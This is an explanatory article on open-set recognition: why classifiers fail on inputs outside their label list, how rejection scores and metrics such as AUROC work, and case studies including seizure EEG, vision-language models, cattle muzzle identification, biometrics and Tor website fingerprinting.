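The best choice of recognizer also depended on whether a developer wanted an app for strangers or a personal device. On new signers, the recognizer in the table had the highest error rate of the three main designs, 60.6% against 55.3% for the best. After adaptation with hand-marked timing, it had the lowest, 17.3% against 21.7% for the runner-up.

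## Inputs that belong to none of the labels

Even a recognizer perfectly adapted to its user's hands can receive a gesture that is not on its list. This breaks the label coverage premise, which a closed-set test cannot check. If nothing else changes and the system never rejects an input, the formula for accuracy in use reduces to $(1-u)a$, where $a$ is the closed-set accuracy and $u$ is the share of unknown inputs. If one input in five is unknown, the Bangla network's accuracy falls from 96.37% to about 77%.

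### Why a classifier always answers

Most neural-network classifiers compute a score for each label, called a logit, and then turn the logits into probabilities with a function called softmax. If $z_k$ is the logit for label $k$, its probability is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Softmax divides by a sum over the listed labels, so their probabilities add up to one and leave nothing for "something else". Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018) point out in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia* that softmax cannot return "none of the known classes".

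A strange input often gets a high probability for one of the labels, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Suppose an app recognizes three signs. A clear photograph of sign A gets logits of 4, 1 and 0, and a photograph of a coffee cup gets 1, −2 and −3. The cup's logits are all lower by 3, so softmax gives both pictures a 94% probability of being A.

Dhamija and colleagues trained a network on the MNIST digits and then showed it handwritten characters from Devanagari, the script used for Hindi. The network gave most of these characters a high probability of being some digit. A network can behave this way and still get a near-perfect score on the MNIST test.

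### Open space and openness

Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues (2013) gave the problem its first formal definition in *Toward Open Set Recognition*. They observed that an ordinary classifier divides the whole space of possible inputs among its labels, including regions where it has seen no examples. If it learns to separate dogs from birds and frogs by drawing a plane between them, it will label a raccoon that falls on the dogs' side a dog.

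They call the region far from the known examples open space. Bendale and Boult (2014), in *Towards Open World Recognition*, make "far" precise by taking everything more than a distance $r$ from any training example. Let $f(x)$ be 1 where the system recognizes input $x$ as a known class and 0 where it does not. Let $\mathcal{O}$ be open space and $S_o$ a large ball that contains both open space and the training examples. The open space risk is

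$$R_{\mathcal{O}}(f) = \frac{\int_{\mathcal{O}} f(x)\,dx}{\int_{S_o} f(x)\,dx}$$

The risk is the fraction of the range of inputs the system accepts that lies in open space. Suppose an app identifies one sign from the angle between thumb and forefinger, and its training examples fill the range from 40 to 60 degrees. If open space begins at a distance $r$ of 5 degrees from the training examples, it is everything below 35 or above 65 degrees. If the app accepts any angle from 30 to 180 degrees, 120 of those 150 degrees are open space, so the risk is 0.8. If it accepts only 30 to 70 degrees, the risk is 10/40, or 0.25.

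An app could reduce the risk to zero by accepting nothing, so Scheirer and colleagues define open-set recognition as finding the function that minimizes a combined risk:

$$R_{\mathcal{O}}(f) + \lambda_r R_{\mathcal{E}}(f)$$

The empirical risk $R_{\mathcal{E}}$ measures errors on the training data, and the constant $\lambda_r$ sets how much those errors count against open space risk.

This definition is useful for designing systems but of little use to a buyer. Open space risk measures the size of a region, and we don't know how often inputs will fall there. The value also changes with the choice of $r$ and of the features. Most importantly, an unknown sign made at 50 degrees would not lie in open space, so the app could have zero open space risk and still misread that sign every time.

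Scheirer and colleagues also proposed a measure of how open a test is. Geng, Huang and Chen (2018), in *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition*, corrected the formula, which could give negative values when a system trained on more classes than it had to identify. In their version, with $N_{\text{train}}$ classes in training and $N_{\text{test}}$ in the test,

$$\text{openness} = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{2N_{\text{train}}}{N_{\text{train}} + N_{\text{test}}}}$$

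A test of the sign app with its 38 known signs and 62 unknown ones has 100 test classes. Its openness is $1-\sqrt{76/138}$, or about 0.26, while a closed-set test has an openness of 0. To reach 0.5, the testers would need 228 unknown signs. The formula uses only the number of classes, so the openness of this test would be 0.26 whether unknown signs made up 1% or 90% of its inputs. It also doesn't measure how much the unknown signs resemble the known ones.

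### Three ways to reject

To reject unknown inputs, a system needs a score that tends to be higher for known inputs than for unknown ones, and an operating threshold below which it answers "unknown". The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability, which softmax assigns to the winning label. In the example with three signs, it is 94% for both the hand and the cup, so no threshold can separate them. The maximum logit is the winning label's score before softmax. It is 4 for the hand and 1 for the cup, so a threshold of 2 would accept the hand and reject the cup.

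Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, developed a more elaborate method called OpenMax, which adds "unknown" to the list of labels after training. It works as follows:

1. For each label, average the logits of the training examples that the network classifies correctly. A typical great white shark, for instance, also scores fairly high on other sharks and on whales, and very low on baseballs.
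2. Measure how far each of these examples lies from its label's average, and fit a Weibull distribution, a standard curve for extreme values, to the largest distances. Bendale and Boult used the 20 largest.
3. For a new input, measure the distance to the average of each of the ten or so highest-scoring labels. The fitted tail converts each distance into a probability that the input is an outlier for that label.
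4. Reduce those labels' logits according to these probabilities, and give the total amount removed to "unknown" as its logit.
5. Apply softmax to the longer list. Reject the input if "unknown" wins, or if the winning probability is below the threshold.

If the cup's pattern of logits is so unusual for sign A that OpenMax moves 90% of A's logit to "unknown" and leaves the other logits unchanged, A's logit falls from 1 to 0.1 and the logit for "unknown" is 0.9. Softmax then gives "unknown" a probability of about 66% and A about 29%.

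Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax with an ImageNet classifier on 80,000 images: 50,000 from the 1,000 known classes, 15,000 from 360 other categories, and 15,000 artificial patterns other researchers had built to fool networks. OpenMax handled 9,847 more images correctly than the network without rejection, and 3,450 more than the network with the best threshold on softmax probability. Bendale and Boult also proved that OpenMax limits open space risk, measured in logit space. However, it often failed on close relatives of known classes, such as another kind of shark, whose logits looked normal. Newer methods now perform much better.

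### Measuring acceptance and rejection together

Researchers most often summarize a rejection score by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen known input scores higher than a randomly chosen unknown one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds, but a deployed system has to use one.

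Two hypothetical systems are each tested on 100 known and 100 unknown inputs. For system A, ten unknown inputs score higher than all the known inputs, and the other 90 score lower than all of them. For system B, ten known inputs score lower than all the unknown inputs, and the other 90 score higher than all of them. In both cases the known input scores higher in 9,000 of the 10,000 known-unknown pairs, so the AUROC is 0.90.

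| | AUROC | Known inputs accepted if at most 5% of unknowns may pass | Unknowns accepted if at least 95% of known inputs must pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.90 | 0% | 10% |
| System B | 0.90 | 90% | 100% |

System A is unsuitable for controlling entry at a door because its most confident answers are all for strangers. System B would work well there, but it would reject too many known inputs for anyone who wanted nearly all of them accepted.

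Real scores also differ in this way. In *Open Horizons*, Bhatti, Karakay and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on six of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and used the other four as unknowns. With one network, two scores based on distance from the training examples had almost the same AUROC, 0.877 and 0.880. With the threshold set to reject 95% of the unknowns, the first score also rejected 52% of the known images, and the second rejected 38%.

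AUROC also ignores whether the system gives known inputs the right label. Dhamija and colleagues therefore proposed the open-set classification rate curve, which plots two quantities as the threshold $\theta$ changes:

- The correct classification rate, $\text{CCR}(\theta)$, is the share of known inputs that get the right label with a score of at least $\theta$.
- The false positive rate, $\text{FPR}(\theta)$, is the share of unknown inputs that score at least $\theta$ and therefore get some label.

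If the system accepts every input, the false positive rate is 100% and the correct classification rate equals the closed-set accuracy. A closed-set test therefore measures one end of the curve that plots correct classification rate against false positive rate.

They adapted the curve from face recognition, where testers report a detection and identification rate at a fixed false-accept rate. The detection and identification rate is the share of searches for enrolled people in which the right record ranks first and scores above the threshold. The false-accept rate is the false-positive rate for identification. If a doorbell camera correctly names 85 of 100 visiting friends and assigns a name to one of 100 strangers, its detection and identification rate is 85% at a false-accept rate of 1%.

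With a threshold in place, the accuracy in use becomes

$$(1-u)\,\text{CCR}(\theta) + u\,[1-\text{FPR}(\theta)]$$

Suppose a threshold lowers the Bangla network's correct classification rate from 96.37% to 90% and rejects 60% of unknowns. If a fifth of inputs are unknown, the threshold raises accuracy from 77% to 84%. But if only one input in a hundred is unknown, accuracy falls from about 95% to 90%, because the system rejects many valid photographs to catch a few unknowns. Accuracy is unchanged when just under 10% of inputs are unknown. This calculation treats all errors as equally serious, and a user may well prefer a refusal to a wrong letter.

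*Operational Open-Set Recognition and PostMax Refinement* (Cruz, Rabinowitz and colleagues, 2024) argues that the usual measures don't tell an engineer which threshold to use. Even the correct classification rate at a fixed false positive rate requires an oracle threshold, which testers can find only by using the test's own unknowns. Cruz and colleagues instead chose a threshold using separate known images and a stand-in set of unknowns, then applied it unchanged to new unknowns. With their PostMax score and one network, total accuracy ranged from 74% to 86% across seven collections of unknowns.

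The choice of stand-ins can also change which method looks best. PostMax beat maximum softmax probability in all seven of those tests. But when Cruz and colleagues set the threshold with easy unknowns and tested it on unknowns that closely resembled the known classes, PostMax scored 63% and maximum softmax probability scored 67%.

### Seizure types outside the training list

Epilepsy treatment depends on the type of seizure, and some types are so rare that a classifier has few examples to learn from. In *A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification*, Bakhtiarvand, Boult and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a classifier encounters such a type. They used 11,296 fifteen-second segments of EEG (the brain's electrical activity, recorded from the scalp) from 206 people, with four common seizure types as known classes and four rare ones as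 unknowns.

In each of four rounds, they trained a classifier on three of the common types and held out the fourth as an additional unknown. The test recordings of known types came from people who were not in the training data, so contributor overlap did not affect the accuracies. Closed-set accuracy ranged from 55% to 74%, depending on which type they held out.

They then tried seven rejection scores. The table gives the range across the seven, averaged over the four rounds and three random splits of the people.

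| | Rare types | Held-out common type, new people |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.55 to 0.66 | 0.54 to 0.58 |
| Known recordings correctly labelled when 10% of unknowns pass | 13% to 26% | 12% to 16% |
| Unknowns accepted when the system keeps 95% of its closed-set accuracy | 76% to 87% | 88% to 91% |

The best score for rare types was the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input lies from the average of each known class, allowing for the spread of the data. Even with this score, a clinic that kept 95% of the classifier's correct answers would mislabel 76% of the rare seizures. If the clinic mislabeled only 10% of them, the share of known recordings labeled correctly would fall from about 65%, the average over the four rounds, to 26%.

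These figures can go into the formula for accuracy in use. If a fifth of recordings showed rare types, a classifier that never rejected anything would be right about 52% of the time. The lenient threshold would raise this to 54%, and the strict one would lower it to 39%. Rejection therefore has almost no benefit here, unless a wrong label does much more harm than no label.

The classifier's mediocre accuracy on known classes probably hurt its rejection of unknown ones, since the two tend to go together. The rare types matter most here, but only 17 people had them, and the differences between the best scores are no larger than the variation between random divisions. In the rounds with a held-out type, the system often rejected recordings from a few people but hardly ever rejected those from most people.

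Bakhtiarvand and colleagues warn that the scores may partly reflect whether a person is new, rather than whether the seizure type is. When they held out generalized non-specific seizures, one score had an AUROC of 0.60 on people absent from the training data and 0.51 on people whose other seizures were in it. I think this is a smaller problem for the figures in the table, because the known recordings in the test also came from new people, so unfamiliarity should have lowered the scores of known and unknown recordings alike.

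### What counts as an unknown input

Whether an input is unknown depends on the list of labels. In *Subject-Level Unknown-Identity Identification from Leap Motion Controller 2 Hand Landmarks* (2026), the labels are people, whom the system identifies from the positions of points on their hands. An ordinary sign made by someone who has not enrolled is an unknown input to that system, but for an app that reads signs it is a known input from a new contributor.

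An idle movement, such as scratching an ear, is clearly unknown to an app with 38 signs. *Towards Open-Set Myoelectric Gesture Recognition via Dual-Perspective Inconsistency Learning* (2024) uses the same definition for gestures read from electrical signals in the muscles. Every possible gesture outside the list is unknown, and unknown gestures appear only in the test. Developers can collect some idle movements and train the app to recognize them as "no sign", but they can't collect them all. Dhamija and colleagues call the collected kinds known unknowns and the rest unknown unknowns.

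Their digit experiment gives an idea of how much such training helps. They added Latin letters to the training data as a background class, and the network then assigned most of the Devanagari characters to that class but still classified many others as digits. If the idle movements in a test are of the same kinds as those in the training data, the test will therefore overstate how well the app handles new kinds.

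A harder case is a sign that differs from a known one by a single finger. Like the scratched ear, it has no correct label in the app, but it may lie very close to the training examples. In *SmoothOperator*, Bahavan, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of difficulty with photographs of birds, aircraft and cars. Some species or models were known, and the benchmark divides the unknown ones into easy and hard by their similarity to the known ones. The results below are for one of the stronger training methods they tried.

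| | Closed-set accuracy | AUROC, easy unknowns (max. softmax / max. logit) | AUROC, hard unknowns (max. softmax / max. logit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 77.3% | 0.818 / 0.830 | 0.726 / 0.715 |
| Aircraft | 85.9% | 0.846 / 0.861 | 0.779 / 0.771 |
| Cars | 93.3% | 0.909 / 0.910 | 0.816 / 0.813 |

Hard unknowns lowered the AUROC by 7 to 12 points out of 100. The choice of score mattered far less, with maximum logit slightly better on easy unknowns and slightly worse on hard ones. An AUROC is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the unknowns, because testers can raise it a good deal by choosing unknowns that look nothing like the known classes.

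A sign app might also try to identify a new sign, which would be more helpful than rejecting it. Poveda-Gutiérrez (2026), in *A Reverse Sign Language Dictionary*, had a model describe a video of a Japanese sign in words and then searched a dictionary for the closest description. Developers can add signs to such a dictionary without collecting videos of them. For signs absent from the training data, the right entry was among the top ten results 21.0% of the time, up from 11.5% before training, so the method is still far too inaccurate to replace rejection.

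A blurred photograph of a known sign is different, because it has a correct label. Geng and colleagues distinguish open-set recognition from the older technique of classification with a reject option, in which a system declines to answer when it can't decide between known classes. *Learning and the Unknown* (2019), a survey of the field, summarizes the difference as "uncertain is not unknown". An app may reasonably reject the photograph and ask the user to hold still and try again, but a test should count that rejection as a missed sign, not as a detected unknown.

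The same reasoning separates a new class from a change of conditions. In the formula for accuracy in use, a new class adds to $u$, while a change of conditions alters how accurately the system recognizes labels it already has. Cruz and colleagues give the example of a system that has to recognize objects in snow or fog. The pictures differ from the training data, but the objects still have their old labels, so the system should not reject them. A detector that rejected everything unfamiliar would do well on a test in which only the unknowns looked unusual, but it would wrongly reject known objects in snow.

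When it is unclear whether an input is a new class or a known class under changed conditions, we can ask what the right output would be. If signers in one region make a letter with a bent thumb and the app should type that letter, the bent thumb is a change of conditions. If the gesture means something the app has no label for, it is a new class. Sometimes we cannot tell from the image alone, and the developers have to decide what their labels mean before anyone can score the test.

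### Models that choose from a list of names

Vision-language models have this problem too, although they learn from huge numbers of images and texts from the internet and a developer can give them any list of names at the time of use. The model compares the image with each name and picks the closest match. Its training data may well have included coffee cups, but if the list contains only signs, it will still label a coffee cup as a sign.

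Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*, conclude that vision-language models remain closed-set because the list of class names they are given is finite. They tested six models on 50,000 ImageNet photographs, running each model on every photograph twice, once with all 1,000 class names on the list and once with the correct name removed. Every answer in the second test was wrong, and a good rejection score would have flagged each one.

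With the best of three simple scores for each model, the AUROC was between 0.80 and 0.85. However, when the threshold kept 95% of a model's correct answers, roughly half of the accepted answers came from the test with the correct name missing. The best model, LanguageBind, did slightly better, with 58% of its accepted answers correct. We calculate from the published counts that it accepted about 53% of the inputs whose correct name was missing.

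The figure of one in two depends on the mix of inputs. Miller and colleagues' comparison had more unknowns than correct answers, which would be true of few applications. If unknowns made up a tenth of that comparison, about 94% of LanguageBind's accepted answers would be correct at the same threshold. LanguageBind would still accept 53% of the unknowns, so that is the more suitable figure for other settings.

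Putting every conceivable name on the list solves the problem only if the model can recognize what the names refer to. *What Remains OOD?* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 vision-language models on 560 concepts. All 37 did worse on roughly the harder half of the images, and newer models were not always better than older ones. Longer lists also give models more names to confuse. When Miller and colleagues added related names to the ImageNet list, the models became less accurate on known classes and worse at rejecting unknown ones.

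They also tried adding nonsense words such as "braxl" to the labels, so that a model could reject an image by matching it to gibberish. With 2,500 of these words, one model's wrong answers fell from 50,000 to 22,872 in the test that left out the correct name. Its accuracy on known classes also fell, from 76.8% to 68.4%, because it matched about 4,000 ordinary photographs to nonsense words.

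## Does closed-set accuracy predict how well unknowns are rejected?

Open-set tests take more work than closed-set ones because somebody has to decide which kinds of unknown inputs to include and then collect them. Developers could skip that work if closed-set accuracy, which they measure anyway, predicted how well a system rejects unknowns. Researchers in some fields act as though it does. *Open-Set Vein Biometric Recognition with Deep Metric Learning* (2026) notes that researchers typically test vein recognition systems only on enrolled users.

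### The evidence that the two go together

The best evidence that closed-set accuracy predicts how well unknowns are rejected comes from *Open-Set Recognition* (Vaze, Han and colleagues, 2022). Vaze and colleagues trained a small network with three methods on five standard image tests. In each test, the network learned some classes and then had to tell them from classes it had not seen. Closed-set accuracy and AUROC, which measures how well the network separated the two groups, had a correlation of 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. This counts against the idea that very accurate classifiers might be worse with unknowns because they have fitted their own classes so closely.

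That figure mixes the effect of better methods with the effect of easier datasets. Handwritten digits are easy to label and easy to tell from other digits, while some collections of photographs are hard in both respects. Pooling them would produce a correlation even if all three methods were equally good. A second experiment avoids this by using only ImageNet. Vaze and colleagues tested trained networks of many designs on two sets of 1,000 unknown categories, a hard set close to the known classes in ImageNet's tree of concepts and an easy set far from them. The correlation between accuracy on known classes and success at rejecting unknowns was 0.88 for the hard set and 0.63 for the easy one. Squaring these values shows that accuracy accounts for about 77% and 40% of the variation in rejection between networks. Among five ResNets, a single family of networks, the correlation was at least 0.99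 on both sets.

Deliberately raising closed-set accuracy, through longer training, more varied training images and similar measures, also improved the rejection of unknowns. On one test of small photographs, the AUROC of maximum softmax probability rose from 0.577 to 0.827. With maximum logit as the score, the plain classifier beat the best specialized methods on four of six standard tests. These results are better evidence than the correlations because only the training changed, not the design of the network. Developers of specialized methods often left out their closed-set accuracy, so some of the progress credited to those methods may have come from better training in general.

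The same pattern appears in a small independent result from *Subject-Level Unknown-Identity Identification from Leap Motion Controller 2 Hand Landmarks*, where the method that was best at rejecting strangers' hands was also the best at telling enrolled people apart.

Vaze and colleagues also object to openness as a measure of difficulty. When they increased the number of randomly drawn unknown ImageNet categories from 1,000 to 10,000, openness rose from about 0.18 to 0.59 by the corrected formula, but AUROC fell by only about 0.6 points out of 100. When they switched from the easy 1,000 categories to the hard 1,000, openness stayed at 0.18, but AUROC fell by 5 to 6 points. A tester who wants a demanding test should therefore look for unknowns that resemble the known classes rather than more unknowns.

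### Confidence in a label and membership of the list

Vaze and colleagues explain the link through calibration. A classifier is perfectly calibrated if its probabilities match its success rate, so that it is right about 70% of the inputs to which it gives a probability of 70%. If $\hat y$ is the predicted label, $y$ the correct one and $f(x)$ the probability of the prediction, then

$$P(\hat y = y \mid f(x) = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1}$$

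With unlimited data, the usual training loss is lowest for a perfectly calibrated classifier. A classifier with fewer test errors should be closer to that ideal, and so should have low confidence where it is likely to be wrong. Every label is wrong for an unknown input, so low confidence should identify the unknowns.

The last step is the weak one, because the definition of calibration covers only inputs whose correct label is on the list. A classifier that labels every known input correctly, always with a probability of 100%, is perfectly accurate and perfectly calibrated. It may still assign 100% to one of its labels when shown an object that isn't on the list, such as a coffee cup.

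Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, object to the whole practice of detecting unknowns with a classifier trained only on known classes. Confidence measures how strongly the classifier favors one known label over the others, not whether the input belongs to any known class. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several known classes, so a network is unsure which label to choose. Confidence scores separated these known images from unknown ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Pictures of striped textures, which belong to no known class, got the same confidence as ordinary known images. Across 14 ImageNet models, thresholds that accepted 95% of known images also accepted, on average, more than 60% of unknown ones.

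Sometimes the network has not learned the features that distinguish an unknown class from the known ones. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. That training did not require the network to learn how cats differ from dogs, and a score based on distance from the training examples had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

Larger models learn more of these differences, but slowly. To estimate the limit, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on each network's internal features, using both known and unknown images. A deployed system would not have those unknown images for training. Even with the largest network they tried, the classifier's AUROC was more than 5 points below perfect on the more difficult unknowns. They treat this shortfall as error that no rejection score can remove, although a linear classifier only approximates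 the best possible one.

Their most striking figures come from a language model that was 96.3% accurate at deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. At the 95% threshold, it accepted more than 90% of the inputs from two other collections. But one of these, SNLI, has the same task and three labels, so accepting its inputs is correct under the definitions used here. The other, QNLI, asks whether a sentence answers a question, which makes it a fairer example of unknown inputs. The model accepted about 92% of them.

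None of this refutes the correlation. A network that separates 1,000 classes has to learn many features, and some of these will also help it reject unknowns. But that help is a by-product, and the amount depends on which unknowns appear.

### From a ranking to an error rate

Even a perfect correlation between closed-set accuracy and rejection of unknowns would show only which classifiers reject unknowns better, not whether the better of two accepts 5% of them or 60%. In Vaze and colleagues' tests of one network design, closed-set accuracy was 97.1% for recognizing car models and 91.7% for aircraft models, but AUROC on hard unknowns was 0.82 for both.

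AUROC doesn't determine an error rate either. *TriScore* (2026) compares rejection scores on four standard tests. Three of the better scores had average AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.85. When the threshold was set to correctly accept 95% of knowns or correctly reject 95% of unknowns, about half of the other group was still wrongly rejected or accepted. Maximum softmax probability had a higher AUROC on one CIFAR test than on another (0.855 against 0.805), but it also had a higher error rate at the 95% threshold (70% against 55%).

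Ranking methods by closed-set accuracy can give a different order from ranking them by how well they reject unknowns. In network security, a detector trained on known kinds of attack also has to notice new ones. In *A Novel Contrastive Loss for Zero-Day Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), the method with by far the best AUROC on new kinds of attack had lower closed-set accuracy than its rivals. Li and Shelhamer (2026), in *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy*, studied methods that keep adjusting a classifier during use so that it can cope with blurred or noisy images. Recent methods were more accurate than earlier ones on the known classes, but they struggled to combine this with rejecting unknown ones.

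The ranking of methods can also depend on which unknowns are chosen. *Hi-OSCAR* (2025) recognizes activities such as walking from body-worn sensors, and its tests leave out one activity at a time as the unknown. Every method's results varied greatly with the activity left out. When that activity was riding a tram, an older method beat Hi-OSCAR.

Closed-set accuracy also can't help developers choose a rejection score, because adding a score doesn't change the classifier's accuracy. On rare seizures, the classifiers that Bakhtiarvand and colleagues trained had an AUROC of 0.55 with maximum softmax probability and 0.64 with the energy score, which also comes from the logits.

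Pretraining complicates the comparison further. In the ImageNet experiment, a vision transformer rejected unknowns better than its accuracy would suggest. Vaze and colleagues point out that its developers had first trained it on a larger version of ImageNet that included the test's unknown categories. Vaze's team therefore started from a network trained on pictures of places for its tests on birds, cars and aircraft.

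That precaution is harder to take with models trained on the open web. *Unmasking Face Embeddings* (Rubab, Tong and Ross, 2026) shows that such models can name well-known people from their faces even when nobody has enrolled them. If a face recognition test uses celebrities as its unknown people, a web-trained model may have seen all of them in training. Even if it rejects them reliably, it may not do as well with someone it has never seen, such as a courier at the door.

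### Strangers and the highest score in the gallery

In *Open-Set Biometrics*, Su, Kim and colleagues (2024) dispute the common belief that a powerful biometric model will do well whether or not strangers appear. In a closed-set test, the right record only has to score higher than the other records for the same photograph, but rejecting strangers requires scores that are comparable across photographs.

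Suppose a doorbell camera has records of two friends. Asha's photograph scores 0.90 against her own record and 0.40 against Ben's. Ben's scores 0.55 against his own record and 0.30 against Asha's. The camera identifies both correctly, so its closed-set accuracy is 100%. Then a stranger arrives and scores 0.60 against Ben's record. Any threshold low enough to recognize Ben will also misidentify the stranger as Ben.

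A stranger is wrongly accepted when their highest score against the gallery passes the threshold. Su and colleagues argue that the usual training methods neglect this, because they pay no special attention to the highest wrong scores. Their alternative imitates an open-set test during training. *Person Recognition at Altitude and Range* (2025) describes the method and uses it to recognize people at long distances. The program divides each batch of training images into a small gallery and a set of searches, and leaves some of the people out of the gallery. It then penalizes three errors: an enrolled person who scores below the threshold, an enrolled person whose record does not rank near the top, and a high score for a stranger.

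This training improved open-set results for recognizing faces, recognizing gait and matching people between cameras. Closed-set results also improved, so the experiments are compatible with the correlation. But they count against the stronger claim that a good closed-set classifier is enough, because training aimed directly at strangers gave a further benefit.

### Cattle muzzles and a threshold carried over

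Most of these problems appear together in a study of cattle. Farmers usually identify their animals by ear tags, which can tear, fall off or be swapped to commit insurance fraud. Each animal also has a unique pattern of ridges on its muzzle, which a phone can photograph. Earlier muzzle recognition systems reached about 99% accuracy, but only on enrolled animals, while real herds keep gaining calves and newly bought animals.

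BC, Chaudhary and Nepal (2026), in *Open-Set Cattle Muzzle Identification*, used 4,643 photographs of 249 beef cattle. Their system converts each photograph into a list of 512 numbers and enrols an animal by averaging the lists from several of its photographs. It then compares a new photograph's list with every enrolled average. If the similarity to the closest one reaches the threshold, the system returns that animal, and otherwise it labels the photograph "unknown". They tested both their own hybrid network and MegaDescriptor-L, a large model pretrained to tell individual animals apart.

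Each of five rounds split the cattle into 124 animals for training and enrolment, 50 as unknowns for choosing the threshold, and 75 as unknowns for the final test. The table gives averages over the rounds. "Detection" is the detection and identification rate for enrolled animals.

| | Hybrid | MegaDescriptor-L |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-set accuracy | 99.53% | 99.86% |
| Detection at 1 false accept in 100, oracle threshold | 96.4% | 98.1% |
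| Detection at 1 false accept in 1,000, oracle threshold | 93.6% | 96.1% |
| Detection, threshold carried over from the 50 unknowns | 96.5% | 98.2% |
| False accepts at that threshold (target 1%) | 1.03% | 2.44% |

The closed-set scores are too close to 100% to be very useful. Each round had roughly 580 test photographs of enrolled animals, so the two accuracies correspond to about three mistakes and one mistake per round. The error rate changes much more when the system must also reject unknown animals. At one false accept in 1,000, the hybrid fails on 6.4% of photographs of enrolled animals, compared with 0.5% in the closed-set test.

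The results so far support Vaze and colleagues, since the more accurate network is also better at detecting unknowns. But an oracle threshold depends on the test's own unknowns, a practice Cruz and colleagues criticized. When BC and colleagues set the threshold on one group of unknown cattle and applied it unchanged to another, the hybrid almost exactly met its target of 1% false accepts. MegaDescriptor-L, the better network on every other line of the table, accepted nearly two and a half times as many unknown cattle as intended. BC and colleagues advise farms to set the threshold using their own unenrolled animals.

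Some of the overshoot may be chance. The 50 animals used to set the threshold had about 930 photographs in total, so the threshold for a 1% target depends on the nine or so highest-scoring photographs. One animal that resembles an enrolled cow could supply several of those. The figures at one false accept in 1,000 are even less reliable, because they depend on one or two false accepts per round.

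An early version of the experiment shows how much damage this can do. It gave a detection rate of 23.8% at one false accept in 1,000, with a standard deviation of 20.9 points. BC and colleagues traced the result to three defects:

- They had trained one model and then divided the animals again for each test, so some of the "unknown" animals had been in its training data.
- They had chosen which version of the network to keep by its score on the same photographs that they used for the final result.
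- The collection listed some animals under two names, and at such a strict setting a single duplicate can determine the threshold.

The third defect most easily explains the low figure. If a cow is enrolled under one name and treated as a stranger under another, the "stranger" matches the gallery almost perfectly. To reject it, the threshold has to rise above that match, so the system also rejects most of the enrolled animals. The second defect would normally raise a score instead, so leaked data can make an open-set result look better or far worse. The final version removed 19 duplicate identities and used a newly trained model for every round.

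Even the corrected detection rates come from animals whose other photographs had helped train the network. A farm that buys the system will mostly enrol animals the network has never seen, so the study's results for such animals are probably the most useful to a buyer. When BC and colleagues enrolled unseen animals from eight photographs each, the right record ranked first about 97% of the time with either network, but only 88% to 89% of the photographs also passed the threshold. With a single enrolment photograph, the figures were 91% to 93% and 76% to 78%.

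All the photographs show one herd and were taken at one site with one camera. The cattle were Angus, Angus–Hereford crosses or crosses of Continental and British breeds. The study did not test muddy muzzles, ageing animals or a second farm, so the 2.44% might be higher or lower under those conditions.

The choice of rejection score mattered less than one might expect. For cattle, plain similarity did as well as any of five alternatives at all three false-accept rates, and OpenMax was nearly eight points worse at one false accept in 100. Earlier tests on faces had given a different result. In *Toward Open-Set Face Recognition*, Günther, Cruz and colleagues (2017) found that a method based on extreme values did better than a threshold on plain similarity scores, and they called it a widespread misconception that such a threshold is a good way to reject strangers.

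### Websites recognized from encrypted traffic

Security researchers who study the Tor network have argued about the same inference for more than a decade. Tor hides which websites people visit by encrypting their traffic and relaying it through three volunteer-run computers. The timing and direction of the data remain visible, and a classifier can sometimes recognize a page from them. This is called website fingerprinting. Researchers in this field call closed-set tests "closed-world" and open-set tests, which add visits to pages outside the classifier's list, "open-world".

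Cai, Nithyanand and Johnson (2014), in *New Approaches to Website Fingerprinting Defenses*, took a position much like the one Vaze and colleagues later reached for images. They accepted that closed-world experiments cannot establish whether an attack would succeed in the real world, but concluded that they were still good for comparing attacks and defences. Their reason was that earlier work had shown how to turn a closed-world attack into an open-world one, with better closed-world results leading to better open-world results. The accuracy level itself depended on an arbitrary choice of how many sites to list. In the results they collected, one method identified 83.7% of visits with 100 sites on the list and 50.6% with 800.

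Wang (2018), in *Optimizing Precision for Open-World Website Fingerprinting*, argued that closed-world tests had led researchers to improve the wrong quantity. Those tests reward recall, the share of visits to listed pages that the classifier identifies. In the open world, an observer also needs precision, the share of alarms that are correct. Wang's version makes the mix of traffic explicit. If users make $r$ visits to other pages for every visit to a listed page, precision is

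$$\pi_r = \frac{\text{TPR}}{\text{TPR} + \text{WPR} + r\,\text{FPR}}$$

TPR is recall, WPR is the share of visits to listed pages that the classifier assigns to the wrong listed page, and FPR is the share of other visits that it mistakes for listed ones. With 1,000 other visits for each visit to a listed page, the best existing classifier had a precision of 0.014, so about 70 of every 71 alarms were wrong. Wang added a second step that withdraws doubtful alarms, and precision rose to 0.78. The second step also lowers recall, which would count as a loss in a closed-world test.

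*Reality Check for Tor Website Fingerprinting in the Open World* (Shadbeh, Khajavi and Wang, 2026) tested website fingerprinting with real Tor traffic as the unknown inputs, recorded without users' addresses or destinations. Few open-set tests in any field have unknowns from actual use. The visits to the 103 listed pages came from the researchers' own automated browsers. With classifiers trained on visits from Australia and tested on visits from Canada, the best method had a precision of 0.956 and a recall of 0.922 when 9% of visits were to listed pages. Most researchers had doubted for years that website fingerprinting would work outside the laboratory.

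This is strong open-world performance, and better than an earlier test on real traffic had suggested. Shadbeh and colleagues think the earlier classifier did worse mainly because its training data were labelled by website instead of by page, and some labels had as few as ten examples. Their figures are somewhat inflated, since they chose each method's threshold to give the best result on the test itself. The automated browsers also loaded pages more tidily than people do.

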